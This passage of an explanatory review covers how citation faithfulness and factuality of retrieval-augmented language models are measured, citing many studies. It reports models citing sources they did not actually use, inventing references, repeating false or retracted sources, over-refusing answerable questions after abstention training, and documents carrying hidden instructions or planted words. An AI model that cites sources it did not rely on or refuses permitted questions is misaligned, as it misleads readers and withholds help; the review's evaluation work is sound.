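Calibration reflects the system as it was when people labelled its answers. Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on 50 labelled examples written by GPT-4, then applied it to answers from small open models. The share of answers without an error could fall below the target, especially at strict targets and on mathematics. Some entailment scores remained reliable when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they kept few correct claims and were less reliable with two other models. An operator who replaces the model should therefore label a new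 set of answers and recalibrate, even if users keep asking the same kinds of questions.

In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims with plausible false ones written by GPT-5-nano. The share of answers without an error dropped sharply, in mathematics even at 10%. The test is harsh because it makes the answers worse after calibration, and no fixed cut-off could be expected to compensate for that. But a real system could get worse in a similar way, for instance if a change to the prompt made the model guess more often.

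Adding false claims to the calibration answers as well restored the target success rate, provided there were at least as many as in the new answers. But this left many more answers empty, and an operator can't know in advance how many false claims new answers will contain.

### Common topics and rare ones

Even when nothing changes, the guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose nine in ten questions concern common topics and 95% of the filtered answers to them are free of errors. If only 45% of the answers on rare topics are, the overall rate is

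$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$$

The system keeps its promise, but a patient with a rare disease gets an answer with an error more often than not.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, measured this effect on eight topics, with a target success rate of 80%. When they applied one cut-off to Gemma 3 12B's answers on all topics, the success rate was 87.7% for movies but 65.1% for artworks.

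Their remedy is to adjust the cut-off to each question. A small neural network learns from one set of labelled questions to predict, from the content of a question, how much uncertainty its claims can have before errors appear. Call this prediction $\hat\tau(x)$ for question $x$, and let $u(c)$ be the uncertainty of claim $c$, so that a higher value means more doubt. The system keeps the claim if

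$$\frac{u(c)}{\hat\tau(x)} \le \hat q$$

where $\hat q$ is a single limit calibrated on a separate set of questions. Because the network never saw those questions, the overall guarantee holds even if its predictions are bad. If they are good, the success rates of different topics move closer together, but nothing guarantees the rate for any one topic.

A simpler way is to calibrate each topic separately. This gives a guarantee for each topic, but someone has to define the topics in advance and label enough questions for each. If a tenth of the questions are on a rare topic, 200 random calibration questions will include only about 20 on it.

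Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, take a third approach. Their method aims for the target in every group that the operator defines, and improves the claim scores at the same time. It can also issue a weaker guarantee for a question when the usual one would leave too little of the answer. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared all of these, but with the target fixed at 80%:

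| Method | Lowest topic | Highest topic | Average distance from 80% | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 65.1% | 87.7% | 6.45 points | 83% |
| Adjusted to each question | 77.7% | 81.4% | 0.85 points | 82% |
| Separate cut-off for each topic | 79.3% | 81.0% | 0.50 points | 82% |
| Cherian and colleagues' method | 81.2% | 82.8% | 2.12 points | 89% |

Adjusting the cut-off to each question made the topics much more equal without deleting more claims overall, though its results varied more between random splits of the data. None of the methods solves the larger problem, shown in the last column. With a single cut-off, the filter removed 81% of the correct claims, almost the same as the 83% it removed of all claims. The score came from the model's own probabilities and was only modestly better than chance at separating correct claims from wrong ones. On average, fewer than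 five claims per answer remained.

### When the search misses the evidence

Some designers apply the same method earlier, to the retrieved passages. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, set a cut-off so that each relevant passage has at least a 95% chance of reaching the model. With one way of scoring passages, this removed 22% of the retrieved text and raised the score for answer quality from 0.69 to 0.72. With another, it removed 47% and raised the score to 0.71. The guarantee does not cover what the model then writes.

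Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use conformal prediction to pick passages for and against each claim. If the search has found any supporting passages, the method has a stated probability of showing the reader at least one, and the same holds for contradicting passages. They warn that "inclusion is not truth". In a small trial, a live search found no supporting passage for 176 of 194 claims, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The system still labelled more than half of the claims without support as supported. The trial was an unusually bad case, since most of the claims were the model's remarks that information was missing.

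Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, argue that the retriever can break exchangeability. They calibrated a passage filter on the scores of correct passages at a 10% error rate, so they expected it to accept at least one passage for about 90% of questions. On two sets of financial questions, it did so for only 61.4% and 75.8%. The keyword search often left the correct passage out of its top ten results. A passage that the search doesn't return has no score, so the calibration covers only searches that returned the correct passage.

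Filtering then made the answers worse on both financial sets. The share consistent with the reference answers fell from 65.3% to 49.7% on one and from 59.7% to 49.5% on the other. On a set of expert questions, where the search worked well, filtering raised the share from 53.0% to 59.5%. Geissler and colleagues recommend that, before relying on the filter, users measure how often it accepts at least one passage and treat a rate far from the expected one as a warning.

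This objection is weaker against filters that delete claims, because the unit of calibration can be the whole question. If every calibration question goes through the same search, writing and scoring as a live one, searches fail equally often in both groups, and the questions remain interchangeable. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator calibrates only on questions for which the search succeeded. Published tests often do something similar. Chen and colleagues supplied a suitable reference text for every question, and Rehman and Yeh chose only questions with usable evidence in Wikipedia. A cut-off from such questions would probably be too lenient for a live system. An operator should instead calibrate on a random sample of real questions, including those that the documents can't answer. This will usually raise the cut-off and leave more answers empty, which is the right result for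 questions without evidence.

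## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

The checks described so far compare an answer with a source. They can't show whether the model took the claim from that source, because it could have written the same sentence and citation from memory.

Whether the model used a source depends on what it would have written if that source had been different or missing. A tester can change the documents and run the model again, hide the cited text and measure the effect on the answer, or inspect the model's internal activity as it writes. A system that finds its citations only after writing the answer needs no such test, because it didn't use them to write the answer.

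### Changing a fact in the documents

The simplest test is to change "18%" to "28%" in the report on the asthma trial. If the model then writes 28%, it took the figure from the report. If it still writes 18% and cites the report, it answered from memory and cited a text that contradicts it.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) applies this test to open models with up to 14 billion parameters. It replaces the disputed value in every passage that contains it. The table shows how often the four largest models attached a citation to a claim, broken down by where the claim came from.

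| Model | Claims from memory with a citation | Claims from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 of 38 (95%) | 392 of 417 (94%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35 of 35 (100%) | 373 of 390 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50 of 56 (89%) | 209 of 224 (93%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 of 70 (94%) | 362 of 371 (98%) |

Most claims followed the altered passages, and only 8% to 20% came from memory. But the models attached citations to both kinds of claim about equally often, so readers can learn almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking whether it has a citation.

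A tester should first ask the model each question without any documents. If the model never learned the 18% figure, an answer of 28% shows only that it had no competing memory.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a related test on legal decisions, where a model gives a rule as the reason for its verdict. They kept the facts fixed and asked about an unrelated rule instead. For contracts, they also looked at 12 cases per model in which the right answer changed with the rule. The models changed their verdicts in only 50.0% to 66.7% of these cases. Some of the failures to change were probably ordinary mistakes, because the models were only 58% to 77% accurate on the contract task.

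In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe". The models then chose a different legal holding in at most 21.7% of cases, though the surrounding text may have been enough to identify the right one. The samples were small, at 30 or fewer cases per model. Still, when a model names the correct rule, as the prompt told these models to do, that does not show that its verdict depends on the rule.

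### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues kept the facts unchanged and tested whether a few matching words could lead a model to cite a passage. They used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. For each question from Natural Questions, they gave the model five Wikipedia passages.

Wallat and colleagues asked the model who played Apollo Creed in "Rocky", and it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. They then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

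They planted words in three kinds of passage and kept only the tests in which the original statement appeared again, because otherwise they had no matching claim whose citations they could compare.

| Passage with the planted words | Tests | Statement appeared again | Planted passage cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant to the question but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
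| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited (273 of 476), for the type of passage it cited most often. The experiment did not measure what share of the model's citations in normal use lack faithfulness. The figure would be 39% if tests in which the statement changed counted as tests in which the model did not cite the planted passage.

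An extra citation also doesn't show that the original ones were unfaithful. In the "Rocky" example, the model may well have taken the name from the first two passages and then cited every passage that contained it. The experiment does show that matching words can be enough for the model to cite a passage, even one about something else.

Wallat and colleagues checked whether the planted passages could have produced the answers by themselves. For the relevant but uncited passages, the model repeated its statement in 57 of 273 cases when it saw only the planted passage, and in 111 when it saw only the passages it had originally cited. They had expected almost no repeats with the planted passage alone and more than 111 with the cited passages. This may be partly because the model's wording changes whenever its input does, which makes any test of this kind noisy.

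Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B with a stricter design. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the planted passage had to replace the original one. They also subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without the planted words:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

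For relevant but uncited passages, the effect was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the model, the citation rule and the way of choosing the planted words all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

Subtracting the score without the planted words matters most for passages that the model already cites elsewhere in its answer. If a tester counts a citation anywhere in the answer, these passages score 100% without the planted words, because the tester chose them for having a citation. The 79% to 90% they score with the planted words is therefore less alarming than it looks. Counting only citations attached to the claim in question gives an effect of 10.6% to 19.7%.

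Even a clean result can be read in two ways. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model stated that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions the Joker, the model cited the summary instead. They regard this as an unfaithful citation, but the model may have been following instructions, because it was prompted to answer only from the passages and the edited summary comes close to stating the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies.

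They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None was measurably less susceptible to the planted words, and one was slightly more susceptible on one dataset. The test would probably have detected a difference of seven percentage points. The rewards did not depend on which passage a sentence cited, so the agents were not penalized for wrong citations. However, all the models received fixed passages, and the agents might cite differently when they run their own searches.

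### Hiding the cited text

Instead of adding or changing text, a tester can remove a source and measure how much less likely the model's own answer becomes:

$$\text{drop} = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all sources}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all sources except } s)$$

Suppose the model gives "18%" a probability of 0.90 when it has the trial report. If the probability falls to 0.02 without the report, the model depended on the report for the figure. If the probability falls only to 0.85, the model could have produced the figure anyway. It may have ignored the report, or it may have used the report but also learned the figure in training. A similar problem arises when two documents contain the figure, because removing either one has little effect while the other remains.

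Testing every source separately is slow, since each one requires another run of the model. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many at once:

1. Split the input documents into sentences.
2. Pick a random subset of the sentences, delete the rest, and compute the probability $p$ that the model would still write the statement in question.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
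4. Fit a formula that predicts the probability from which sentences were present.

The formula is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ was present and 0 if not. The weight $w_j$ is that sentence's score. If a sentence has a weight of 4 and the statement had a probability of 95%, removing the sentence lowers the probability to about 26%. The fitting procedure, called Lasso, pushes most weights to zero, which suits this problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

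ContextCite can find a source that the model misread. If the model turns "attacks fell by 18%" into "attacks rose by 18%", an entailment checker finds no support for the claim, while ContextCite would point to the sentence the model misread. ContextCite can also identify a document that contains hidden instructions for the model. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, such an instruction received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

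*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that the weights apply to only one statement, so an operator has to refit them for each new one. Adding scores also works badly when sources overlap. If either of two sentences is enough to support the statement, removing one has almost no effect but removing both has a large effect, which a sum can't represent.

MIRAGE, a method by Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first finds the words in an answer that depend on the documents at all. For each token, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the documents:

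$$m_i = \text{KL}\left(P_i^{\text{with}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{without}}\right)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the documents make no difference. In the asthma answer, it would probably be high for "18%" and low for "the". For each token with a high value, MIRAGE then finds the token that would have been most likely without the documents. It calculates how much a small change to each input word would shift the relative likelihood of the two tokens, and cites the documents that contain the most influential words.

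On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE's citations agreed with human labels 79% to 87% of the time on average, depending on its settings. An entailment checker given English translations reached 84%. But the annotators labeled whether a document supported the answer, so these scores don't measure how well MIRAGE detects which document the model used.

### Comparing the model's citations with what it relied on

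*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept audio, video and images as well as text. The method uses the model's attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each part of its input when it writes a token. It adds up the weights on each passage, image or second of a recording. The simpler method of finding the single position with the most weight fails for video, where one second covers hundreds of positions and the highest weight nearly always falls on the question.

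High attention to a part of the input does not prove that the answer depends on it. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced the selected parts with silence, black frames or blank text of the same length, and measured how much the probability of the model's response fell. They then subtracted the effect of replacing the same number of random parts.

They also asked Qwen2.5-Omni 7B to cite its evidence and compared the cited parts with the ones OmniTrace selected:

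| Input | Responses with a valid citation | Effect of hiding OmniTrace's selection, compared with hiding the model's own citations |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 82% | 1.7 times as large |
| Audio | 38% | 3.1 times as large |
| Video | 31% | About the same |

Of the 120 audio responses that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. Asking for citations also cut this model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%, so an operator should measure accuracy with and without the request.

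For the other two models, the audio parts they cited again mattered less than the parts OmniTrace selected, but the video seconds and document quotes that MiniCPM-o 4.5 cited mattered more. OmniTrace worked poorly on documents for MiniCPM-o 4.5, with only about a quarter of the effect of methods that hide text repeatedly, until Yan and colleagues trained it on data from that model. They had chosen its standard settings using Qwen2.5-Omni, which may have favored Qwen2.5-Omni. OmniTrace also needs access to attention weights, which hosted models usually don't provide.

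### Swapping internal activity between runs

Activation patching can show which internal components make a model add a citation. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant one-sentence document and once with an irrelevant one of the same form. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda."

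After the model had written the answer, they compared its score for an opening bracket, which would start a citation, with its score for a period, which would end the sentence. Call the difference between the two scores $D$. They then copied the internal values at one location from one run into the other and computed how much of the behavior came with them:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

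If $D$ is 4 with the relevant document, −6 with the irrelevant one and −1 after patching, the copied values restored half of the difference.

One important location was the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying the values at that word could restore or remove the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Those values apparently encode that the same name appeared in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite largely by matching names, in a process partly separate from the one that produces the answer.

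They then adjusted the components they had found. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening the ones needed for a citation removed 9 of 13 spurious citations. These results confirm that the components control citing, but a model that cites more often does not necessarily use its sources more. Across the full set of questions, strengthening the components also slightly increased citations to irrelevant documents.

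The same adjustment barely improved citation accuracy on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each require several documents. Across 6,808 questions, the share of responses citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The scoring missed some citations in other formats, such as "from Document 1", but the result is still far too low to be useful.

The study covers one small model, and the patching used short questions built from a single template. An irrelevant document would normally be about another country, so the model could have recognized the relevant one just by matching names. Testing with a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would distinguish name matching from recognizing relevance. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not test directly whether answering and citing rely on the same components.

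### Does it matter whether the model used the source?

A reader can verify a claim by checking the cited source, even if the model didn't use that source to produce the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source that supports a claim corroborative and a source that influenced the output contributive. In the paper's example of a generated legal document, corroborative sources show whether the document complies with local law, even if the model had never seen them.

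The source that most influenced the model may be a poor one to show a reader. In Yan and colleagues' document test, the methods that measured influence by hiding text matched human-marked evidence less closely than OmniTrace did.

Wallat and colleagues argue that a claim that a model makes from memory should have no citation, or should name "model memory" as its source. Otherwise readers may trust the answer because they trust the document, although the document played no part in it. The strongest argument for this is that a citation added to a remembered claim is correct only as long as the model's memory and the source agree.

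Suppose a hospital's system always answers from memory and then cites the closest guideline. In a test, memory matches the guidelines for 98% of claims, so the system looks excellent. The hospital then revises the guidelines behind a fifth of the claims, and the remembered versions of those claims are now wrong. The share of supported claims falls to

$$0.8 \times 98\% \approx 78\%$$

A system that took its claims from the guidelines would have changed its answers when the guidelines were revised. Before the revision, evaluators could not have used the support rate to distinguish it from a system that took its claims from elsewhere. They could have done so by changing a few facts in the guidelines and checking whether the answers changed.

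Someone on the other side could reply that a support check would catch the outdated claims, since the new guidelines contradict them. That is true of a perfect check. With a checker that catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the share of unsupported claims among those that pass would rise from about 0.5% to about 6%. How much use matters therefore depends partly on how well someone checks support in every answer, and partly on the purpose of the citation:

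| Purpose | Must the source support the claim? | Must the model have used it? |
|---|---|---|
| A reader checks a claim before relying on it | Yes | No |
| A hospital revises a guideline and expects the answers to change | Yes | Yes |
| An agency gives the cited rule as the reason for an automated decision | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer looks for the document that caused a false answer | No | Yes |
| A lawyer asks which earlier documents a generated draft borrowed from | No | Yes |

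In the last case, the documents may be in the training data, and changing or hiding text in the model's input can't identify those.

The most practical test for the hospital is to change facts in the documents, because this works on a hosted model without access to its internal values. The operator could choose 100 facts that the model gives correctly without documents, change each one in a copy of the guidelines, and count how often the model still gives the old version. If it gives the old version 8 times, the true rate for similar facts is probably between 4% and 15%. The operator should repeat the test after any change to the model or the prompt.

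## When the source is wrong, missing or about something else

If a hospital changes a guideline and the system's answers change with it, the system is using the hospital's documents. But it will also repeat a guideline that is wrong, and it can accurately quote a document about the wrong drug. The error is then in the choice of source, and comparing the answer with that source may not reveal it.

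### Evidence about the wrong subject

Suppose a user asks about a new asthma drug, and the search finds only a trial report on an older one. The model writes, "Attacks fell by 18% on the drug," and quotes those words from the report. The quotation is exact and matches the claim, but the reader will think "the drug" means the new one.

Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, tested 13 models for this error, which they call deceptive grounding. Under the conditions most likely to provoke it, the models made it in 8% to 87% of cases. Extra training on medical text did not protect against it, and some medical models reached 86.7%.

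When the researchers removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the documents, the error disappeared, but the models invented evidence instead. Filtering out documents about other drugs is therefore not enough unless the system also abstains when nothing is left.

In a system already in use, Caruzzo and colleagues found deceptive grounding for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, probably because less has been published on them and the search returns material on older, related drugs instead.

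An evaluator using Rashkin and colleagues' "according to the source" test would first write the new drug's name into the claim, and so would catch the asthma error. But an answer can also name the older drug correctly and present its results as a reason to take the new one. Each claim then passes the test even when written out in full, because the error is in how the claim relates to the question.

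Caruzzo and colleagues propose a remedy: checking whether the cited evidence applies to the subject of the question. In their evaluation, 97.0% of the answers this check flagged had the error, and it caught 98.7% of the errors. The 97.0% figure depends on how common the error is. If half the answers in a test had the error, a check with these results would wrongly flag about 3% of the sound answers. If only 7.8% of answers had it, about 73% of the answers flagged by the same check would have the error.

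The mismatch can be much more obvious when a model cites from memory. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to give a PubMed number (a paper's ID in a medical database) for every clinical claim, gave 577 different numbers. Of the papers they led to, 78.9% came from unrelated fields and 15.3% were clinically relevant. A reader who checks only that the paper exists would miss this, but reading the title would usually reveal it.

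### No evidence in the retrieved text

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it allows a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille last weekend makes it sufficient.

Before the model writes anything, a program can check whether the source text contains enough information to answer the question. A support check can only be run once there is a finished claim. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, judged sufficiency correctly in 93% of 115 difficult cases that people had labeled. A text can count as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, so this check doesn't protect against false sources.

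The 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested often answered when the text was insufficient, and they answered 35% to 62% of all such questions correctly. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and many came from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against blocking every such answer. They combine the sufficiency verdict with the model's confidence in its answer, which led to a 2% to 10% increase in the share of given answers that were correct. Blocking is easier to defend in a system that is supposed to provide a supporting source for every claim, because even a correct answer would lack support in the retrieved text.

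Retrieval also made these models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Part of that drop is good, because the documents answered some of the questions. Measuring the harmful part requires questions that neither the documents nor the model's memory can answer.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) describes such a test, built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. The system could search only pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, but 300 of the 1,000 questions were about facts from pages created later. The table gives averages for 27 models, some run both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

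| Retrieval | Admitted not knowing, unanswerable questions | Accuracy, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two more searches, if the model asks for them | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search helped the models greatly, but further searching hardly improved their accuracy and made them less likely to abstain. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B rightly abstained from a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after its first search didn't find the evidence it needed. It then searched further and answered from a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube.

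Larger and newer models were not reliably better at abstaining from unanswerable questions. Training a model to abstain worked, but it also led the model to abstain from answerable questions. After this training, one 3-billion-parameter model abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer and damaged the documents supplied with them, for instance by deleting a key fact or adding a contradiction. Models had to refuse and give the right reason. The best score was 73.0% with short passages and 47.4% with several documents. Because a refusal for the wrong reason counts as a failure, these scores understate how often the models noticed a problem. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal, but refused more than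 60% of the answerable questions.

Some popular metrics cannot detect missing evidence. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a common "faithfulness" score was about 0.90 with retrieved documents and 0.978 with none. Claims lower the score when they contradict the documents, and without documents there is nothing to contradict. An operator can directly test how a system handles missing evidence by removing the passages that answer a question and checking whether the system abstains.

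### False and outdated sources

An answer based on a false source can still pass every check that compares it with that source. In 2026, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact asked several chatbots about claims it was investigating and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most involved pictures and videos, but in one case a Gemini model claimed that King Charles III had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. This single example doesn't show how often chatbots cite false sources. Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

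Having correct sources available may not stop a model from relying on a false one. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document with a false conclusion to the material available to research agents, which are systems that search and read in many steps. The agents often adopted the false conclusion on tasks they had previously solved, even though the other records still contained enough information to work out the right answer. People can also publish pages designed to mislead such systems.

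This complicates the test of changing facts in a hospital's guidelines. If the operator changes a fact in every document, the answer should change too, but if the operator changes it in only one and the others still contradict it, a good system should report the conflict. A model that repeats the most direct statement it finds would pass the first test but would not report the conflict in the second.

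A source that was once right can become outdated. The old Minecraft pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armor for horses, but the game later added copper. Asked in *DeclineCraft* how many points of protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and answered zero instead of four. Without retrieval, 8 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison admitted ignorance significantly less often when they reasoned step by step, and most often gave denials like this one instead.

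The prompt included no warning that the game might have newer items, and Thakur and colleagues did not test whether one would help. An operator could add such a warning, show readers the date of each source, and include questions about recent changes in every test.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers they no longer stand behind, but copies without the retraction notice remain in circulation. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of research papers, and estimated that about a third were in it. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A system that searches only such a collection usually cannot detect the retraction.

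Later citations don't show that a paper is sound, either. In the same study, 53% of 397 retracted papers were cited in work published a year or more after the retraction.

In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles for *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026). The first two questions asked for an overview of the article's topic and for relevant papers on it. The others asked about the article itself, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools marketed for research didn't answer all five correctly for any article. In response to the topic questions, each tool included 2 to 8 of the 15 articles without warning that they had been retracted.

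A tool can also avoid retracted papers for a bad reason. Yao, Gu and colleagues (*AI misuse of retracted literature*, 2025) gave three models the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked which study each conclusion came from.

| Model | Answers that used a retracted paper | Answers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 82 |

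DeepSeek usually invented a paper, which is the only reason it looks safest in the first column. The right response to these questions was to name the retracted paper and add a warning. ChatGPT added a warning in just under two thirds of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok in just under half.

A model judge can't replace looking up whether a paper has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. The opposite mistake was rare, and a check of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted produced 28 false alarms.

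Databases such as Retraction Watch and Crossref record retractions, so a program can look up every cited paper. It should do this when it answers, because a journal may retract a paper after the operator has stored it. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score based on such a lookup:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{citations that support a claim})}$$

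An answer with 40 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, still scores 0.975, even if that paper is the only evidence for the recommended dose. A buyer should therefore also ask what share of answers rely on at least one retracted paper. The retraction lookup finds only papers that journals have already retracted, so it misses false results that nobody has yet reported.

### Sources that disagree

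Suppose one trial finds that attacks fell by 18% and an equally good trial finds no difference. An answer that reports only the first trial can cite it accurately and pass a support check, because the check compares the answer only with the cited report.

Asking the model which source most influenced its answer does not help much. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B several documents for each of 200 yes/no questions and asked which one, if removed, would change its decision the most. The researchers then removed each document in turn to measure its effect. The model named the right document for only 26% of the questions. Some of the misses may have been near ties between documents with similar content, but readers still can't rely on the model's account of which document mattered most.

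The search step can leave out conflicting sources before the model writes anything. Sahoo et al. (2025) describe an "entailment trap", in which a search that ranks passages by similarity of meaning favors those that agree with a claim. Such a search may find a study that links a biomarker to a disease and miss one that reports "no association after adjustment for confounders". The task they worked on requires systems to search separately for supporting and contradicting papers. An operator can do the same and give the model both sets of results.

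### One-sided selection

An answer can mislead by omission even when every claim in it is correct. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) examined answers about disputed diagnoses and the safety of medical procedures in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*. They argue that answers drawn accurately from real documents can still omit critical sources and reinforce a patient's misconceptions.

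The omissions can be large. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited on the same topics, and the best of three newer agents found 25.1%. These figures don't measure whether the missing papers supported the same conclusion.

A search that misses this much can easily return a biased sample. Suppose there are 100 trials of a drug, of which 30 found a benefit and 70 did not. A search that favors positive results finds 12 of the first group and 9 of the second. That is 21% of the trials, and 57% of them report a benefit, compared with 30% of all the trials. An answer could quote all 21 exactly and still make the drug look more effective than the full set of trials suggests.

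Some of the imbalance exists before any search, because people rarely publish denials of things nobody seriously believes, as GopherCite's answer about Red Bull showed. To find the part the system adds, a tester can ask the same question in opposite forms, such as "Does the drug prevent attacks?" and "Does the drug fail to prevent attacks?", and compare the sources. Comparing both sets of sources with the studies in a good systematic review would also reveal omissions they share.

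The table lists the checks that can miss each failure and the ones most likely to catch it.

| Failure | Checks that can miss it | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the wrong subject | Source exists, quotation is exact, source supports each claim, model used the source | Compare the subject of the cited text with the subject of the question |
| No evidence in the retrieved text | Source exists, quotation is exact, answer does not contradict the documents | Judge sufficiency before writing, and check full support afterward |
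| False source | Every comparison of the answer with the cited source | Compare the claim with independent sources |
| Outdated source | Every comparison of the answer with the stored copy | Look up the current version, and test with questions about recent changes |
| Retracted paper | Every comparison with the paper, and a model judge without web access | Look up the paper in a retraction database when answering |
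| Sources that disagree | A support check that sees only the cited source | Search separately for contradicting evidence |
| One-sided selection | Every check of a single claim | Ask the question in opposite forms, and compare the sources with a systematic review |

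## Auditing systems in public use

An outside auditor of a public chatbot or search assistant usually sees only the question, the answer and the links. The auditor can therefore check whether the cited pages exist and support the claims, but usually not whether the model used them. The results may also go out of date, because the operator can change the model or the search step at any time.

A sound audit goes through these steps:

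1. Choose questions at random from real use, and fix the list before seeing any answers.
2. Record the conditions, including the date, product, settings, subscription, login and country.
3. Save each answer on the day it arrives, with the full text of every page it cites.
4. Split the answers into claims and pair each claim with all of its citations. Keep the claims that have none.
5. Have two people label a random sample of the claims separately, without knowing which system wrote them.
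6. Report the error rate per claim and per answer, with an interval for each.

### Questions and conditions

An operator can draw audit questions from its logs, and a buyer can collect them from the staff who will use the product. The form of the questions strongly affects measured accuracy. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the latest BBC news stories. When they removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. In another test, they altered a detail in each question so that it rested on a false premise. Four chatbots that had answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly got between 19% and 70% of these right.

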